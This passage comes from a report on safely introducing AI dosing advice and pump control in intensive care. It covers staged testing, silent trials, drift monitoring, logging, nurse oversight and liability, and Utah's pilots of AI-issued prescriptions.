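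Negligence law partly answers the critics' objection, because it holds a nurse to the standard of a reasonably careful nurse and does not require her to detect problems that no one could have detected. But this may not help her much if she has to spend years defending a claim, or if her employer or licensing board blames her without waiting for a court. A manufacturer may also argue that her approval, rather than its software, caused the harm.

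The human-factors tests that the FDA wants could make the division of blame fairer. If half of trained nurses approved a certain kind of unsafe dose in a realistic test, it would be hard to argue that one nurse was careless for doing the same. The result would also strengthen a claim against the manufacturer, which would have known that its main safeguard often failed, and against a hospital that had seen the data. The nurse would still be responsible for missing errors that nearly everyone catches, such as a tenfold overdose, and for approving a dose without looking at the patient when she had time to.

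## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

A manufacturer tests its system on other hospitals' patients, pumps and records. A hospital that wants to connect the system to Ms Reid's pump must check whether it works there too, and whether it keeps working. Introducing the system in stages reveals many faults before the software can change a dose.

### Five stages

| Stage | What to measure | What justifies moving on | What sends the system back |
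|---|---|---|---|
| Past local records | Correct and missed alerts, alerts per shift | Results meet targets for the unit's own patients | Accuracy far below the manufacturer's figures |
| Silent trial | The same on live data, missing inputs, experts' ratings of hidden recommendations | Live results match those from past records, and unsafe proposals are rare | A faulty data feed or an unexplained fall in accuracy |
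| Alerts only | Response times, treatment given, responses to other alarms | Staff can check the alerts in time | Staff ignore alerts or respond more slowly to other alarms |
| Open-loop advice | Unsafe advice followed, safe advice refused, delays | Staff catch unsafe doses in practice and in simulation | Repeated unsafe advice or careless acceptance |
| Confirmed device action | Approved rate against actual rate, expired commands, harm to patients | Several months without a serious fault, before adding more beds | Any command that reaches the wrong pump or sets the wrong rate |

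The hospital should set its targets before each stage begins, because staff may be tempted to relax a target that the system has just missed. In Ms Reid's unit, the targets might be that at least one alert in three is correct and nurses receive no more than two alerts per patient per day. These figures are illustrative, and a unit with fewer nurses might need stricter ones.

Each stage also has to last long enough to reveal rare errors. If experts review 100 recommendations and find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe recommendations could still be about 3%. They would need to find none in about 600 to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.5%. A 20-bed unit could produce 600 recommendations in a week, but they would come from perhaps 30 patients, and many would be nearly identical. The hospital should therefore set a minimum number of patients as well as a minimum number of recommendations.

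### Testing on past records

*Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke University's innovation institute agrees on targets with clinicians before it develops a model. Along with the usual measures of accuracy, the institute tracks the number of alerts per shift and how long each takes to evaluate. Where possible, it also tests the model on more recent patients and on patients from its community hospitals.

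A model's test results depend heavily on whether the hospital counts patients or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised Epic sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays, including stays outside intensive care. When they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%. When they counted every prediction separately, the figures were 0.62 and 4%. The per-prediction figures are the relevant ones for a hospital that plans to send an alert for every high score.

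Testing also needs to establish which events the model predicts. Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, tested a Korean company's model, unchanged, on 30,487 intensive-care admissions at a second hospital. The overall AUC was 0.96, but 2,129 of the 2,782 events were deaths without attempted resuscitation, and the records did not show which of these followed a decision to withdraw treatment. The AUC was 0.87 for arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation, which is the more relevant figure if the alert is meant to prompt a rescue.

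Past records cannot show whether acting on the alerts would help. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) notes that records in which the planned treatment was not given contain no information about its effect.

### Running the model out of sight

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients' data while staff cannot see its output. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes Stanford's software for running models inside the hospital record, explains that such a trial can reveal wrongly connected data. It can also show that developers selected patients for a study using information available only later. For example, they may have excluded everyone who spent less than a day in intensive care, but nobody knows on admission who those patients will be.

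*Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model* (Alfieri, Zappalà and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test in three general ICUs in Italy and Spain. Every hour, the model estimated whether a patient would develop moderate or severe kidney injury within 24 hours. The test was nearly a silent trial, except that clinicians received an alert when a patient's risk crossed the threshold. Doctors at each hospital checked the diagnoses after patients had left the unit.

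| Hospital | Patients | Patients with kidney injury | AUC | Positive predictive value | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Vittoria, Turin | 104 | 10 | 0.96 | 70% | 20 hours |
| Maggiore, Lodi | 110 | 16 | 0.87 | 39% | 14 hours |
| Joan XXIII, Tarragona | 115 | 23 | 0.82 | 46% | 18 hours |

The AUC had been between 0.89 and 0.95 on past records, so the model did worse than expected in two of the three hospitals. The patient numbers are small, and the plausible range for Tarragona is 0.73 to 0.92. The hospitals also recorded different kinds of kidney injury. All 23 patients in Tarragona met the definition through low urine output, while seven of the ten in Turin met it through a blood test. This difference could explain some of the variation, and a hospital that looked only at the AUC could easily miss it. Alfieri and colleagues also excluded stays shorter than 24 hours,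 which a working system would have to score.

*The silent trial* reports a much bigger problem, found in a fully silent trial outside intensive care. The AUC of a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. Without the trial, clinicians would have received these predictions. The researchers traced the fall to differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

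A silent trial can test recommendations as well as alerts. Experts can judge whether the dose in each hidden recommendation would have been safe for Ms Reid, but they cannot see how she would have responded to it, because she received the dose her nurse chose.

### From visible alerts to a connected pump

Once staff see the alerts, the hospital can measure whether they respond in time, but quick responses don't prove that the alerts help patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews a study in which deaths in hospital were 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. Staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, or to patients who are more obviously ill, and either could affect survival. Stanford's software allows a better comparison because it can randomly choose which predictions clinicians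 see. In an ICU, patients would keep their ordinary alarms whether or not clinicians saw the predictions.

The hospital then tests the recommendations in open loop, with a nurse still entering every rate by hand. If nurses follow half of the unsafe doses recommended in a simulation, the hospital should not connect the system to the pump, because nurses would lose the second look at the patient and the line that they get when entering the rate.

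The last stage should begin with a few beds and a treatment that allows time for correction, such as insulin. If even one command goes to the wrong pump, every bed should return to open-loop advice, since the same fault could affect any of them. It is much less alarming when a nurse refuses a recommendation, because that is part of the nurse's job.

Only 184 (2.2%) of the 8,532 registered AI studies in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* tested semi-autonomous or closed-loop systems, and 125 of those concerned glucose control in diabetes. This category excludes pumps that wait for a clinician's approval. Another 1,802 studies (21%) were silent evaluations, and 3,259 (38%) tested models on past records. Language models assigned these labels, so the counts are approximate.

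### Why accuracy changes

A model can pass every stage of testing and later get worse. Gim and colleagues note that clinical algorithms have lost accuracy after deployment, and that hospitals had to suppress alerts or change thresholds before staff would tolerate them.

A change in patients is one reason a model's alerts can become less reliable. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent run in an emergency setting in May and June 2020. Deterioration followed 10.1% of the X-ray examinations, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. For a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, that change alone would cut the positive predictive value from 67% to 47%.

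Differences in equipment and record-keeping can also give the system wrong values. If a new pressure sensor reads 3 mmHg too high, Ms Reid's true pressure of 66 appears as 69 and her alert comes late. In the study by Gim and colleagues, one hospital entered a letter when staff could not assess a patient's speech, and the other entered 0. The software had to treat both entries as missing, because reading the 0 as a real score would have given the model a false value.

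Software updates can suddenly change the model's output. The hospital can keep a fixed set of old cases, run them through each new version and ask the manufacturer to explain any differences. It can then run the new version silently alongside the old one. This would also catch changes to the electronic record that alter the model's inputs but not the model itself.

Montomoli and colleagues (2024) warn in *Algor-ethics* that decision support changes the intensive-care practice it learned from, which can alter its accuracy. Prompt treatment can make correct alerts look false, just as it can distort the labels in training data. A falling positive predictive value may therefore mean that the model has got worse or that staff are using it well. Reviewing the treatment given after each alert helps to distinguish these explanations. Randomly hiding a small share of predictions would do so more reliably,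 if the hospital's ethics committee agreed.

The hospital has to wait for patient outcomes to measure the model's accuracy, but it can check missing inputs, average readings and alerts per patient every day. If alerts suddenly double, somebody should find out why before the next shift, although the increase does not prove that the model is wrong.

### What to record

Suppose Ms Reid's nurse refuses an increase in noradrenaline because the pressure sensor is too high. A useful record would look like this:

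| Item | Entry | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Pressure 72 falling to 67, dose 0.05, time of each reading | False or outdated readings |
| Model version | Version 4.1, alert threshold 80% | Errors that began with an update |
| Alert time | 02:04:10 | Whether the warning came early enough |
| Response time | Opened after 65 seconds, decided after 110 | Unseen messages, delays and hasty decisions |
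| Decision | Refused 0.07 | Approvals, edits and refusals |
| Reason for refusal | Sensor too high after turning | Faults that the software missed |
| Device action | Pump reports 3.0 ml an hour, unchanged | Differences between the decision and the dose |
| Patient response | Pressure 74 after the nurse moved the sensor | Whether the decision seems right |

The record should show when the nurse opened the message as well as when she decided. In the DeVENT trial, researchers could not tell rejected ventilator advice from advice that nobody had seen. Reasons for rejecting advice need to be quick to enter, or a busy nurse will choose "other". Four or five buttons would probably do, such as "bad reading", "patient has changed" and "already treated", with space for a note.

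A nurse's refusal doesn't prove that the model was wrong, nor does the patient's response show whether the nurse decided correctly. For example, a patient's blood pressure may rise after an approved dose because the sedative wore off. Log entries are more informative when reviewed together. If ten nurses refuse advice in a week because sensors slipped, the hospital has found a fault it can fix.

### Two units with the same acceptance rate

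Suppose two units each receive 1,000 recommendations and approve 950. Nurses in Unit A check the patient and catch most unsafe doses, while nurses in Unit B refuse recommendations more or less at random.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations | 10 | 40 |
| Unsafe and refused | 9 | 2 |
| Unsafe and approved | 1 | 38 |
| Safe and refused | 41 | 48 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

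Reviewing a sample of cases would reveal the problem in Unit B. If experts examined 200 approved recommendations from each unit, they would probably find about eight unsafe ones in Unit B and none in Unit A. At five minutes a case, each unit's review would take about 17 hours. The experts should see only the data available at the time. They should not know what the nurse decided or how the patient fared, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable dose look careless. They would still miss anything the nurse saw but did not write down.

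Reviewing a sample of approved cases would not reveal careless approval in a unit with excellent software. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is unsafe, 200 approved cases will probably contain none, whether or not anyone is checking. Simulation can reveal the problem. If nurses were given 20 unsafe test cases, those like the nurses in Unit A would stop about 18, and those like the nurses in Unit B about one. The hospital would then know that Unit B's nurses were not protecting patients, even if the software was good that month.

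A hospital should also check the test cases themselves. Before their simulation at Imperial, Nagendran and colleagues tried the six cases on other critical-care doctors, who agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. A hospital should drop cases on which its experts disagree. It should scatter the remaining unsafe cases among many routine proposals, because nurses who expect an error will look harder than they do at night. It should run the cases on simulated patients, so that an approved overdose cannot reach a real pump.

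### Patient groups

An average can hide poor performance in one group of patients. Suppose a model catches 80 of 90 deteriorating patients in the largest group but only four of ten in a smaller one. Its sensitivity is 84% overall but 40% in the smaller group. Montomoli and colleagues recommend auditing subgroups with several measures, and name sex, ethnicity and other illnesses as characteristics that can distort the results.

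The hospital should also compare the system's performance by treatment, such as dialysis, and by time of day. Tired staff may approve more of the model's mistakes at night, even if the model is just as accurate then. Skin colour matters for ventilator advice because finger sensors can overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Ten events are too few to judge performance in a group, so hospitals may have to pool their results. Until they have enough events, they should report performance in that group as unknown.

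### Stopping the system and reporting failures

Any nurse should be able to stop device actions for their own patient without asking permission. The senior nurse or doctor on duty should be able to suspend them for the whole unit at any hour. Restarting can wait for a named safety lead who has seen the cause and the correction. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a needless suspension usually wastes time, whereas a dangerous pump command can kill a patient.

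The unit can suspend some functions and leave others running. If commands fail on their way to the pump, the unit can go back to open-loop advice. If the blood pressure data are wrong, the alerts and recommendations have to stop too. Every screen should then show that the model is off, or staff may take the absence of alerts as a sign that Ms Reid is stable.

Staff need to practise working without the AI. During a planned exercise with extra nurses present, the unit could disconnect the software while the pumps continue in their fallback state. Each nurse would find the current dose, the target pressure and the prescribed maximum, then adjust a simulated pump by hand. The hospital can time the nurses and count their errors. Some exercises should take place at night, when fewer people are around to help.

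Incident reports should cover near misses as well as injuries. A command that the pump's hard limit blocked is worth reporting, because the next one might fall just inside the limit. For each incident, the hospital should preserve the record of the recommendation before anyone updates the software. It should send the report to the manufacturer as well as its own safety team, and also make any report the law requires. The logs show the total number of recommendations, so the hospital can tell whether five reports came from 500 recommendations or 50,000.

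Someone also has to be responsible for the process. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a draft Utah law would require hospitals to state in writing which version of each AI tool they run, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output and whom they tell when it fails.

### How Utah loosens review

Utah is already testing staged oversight outside intensive care, with AI that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the three stages of Nolla Health's one-year pilot, which began in autumn 2026. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

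A schedule based on a fixed number of patients is simple, but even after 100 prescriptions without a serious error, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, also measures how often physicians agree with the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 prescription requests, which physicians review in advance, so at most four disagreements are allowed. It requires more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The test counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally, and physicians who see the AI's answer first may agree too readily.

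Progress through such stages is not necessarily automatic. In November 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a practitioner was still authorising every request in an earlier Utah pilot that renews existing prescriptions. In April, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot.

Reviewing prescriptions the next day may be reasonable for a skin cream, because a physician can usually contact the patient before much harm occurs. A noradrenaline error can injure Ms Reid within minutes, so a later review can improve the system but comes too late to protect her. Utah's draft law makes a similar distinction. According to Nonalgorithmic, it would not count checks of a sample, or checks made after the output has reached the patient, as meaningful review. Approval by an overloaded, rushed or poorly informed clinician would not count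 either, which could describe a night nurse with two unstable patients and 60 proposals in a shift.
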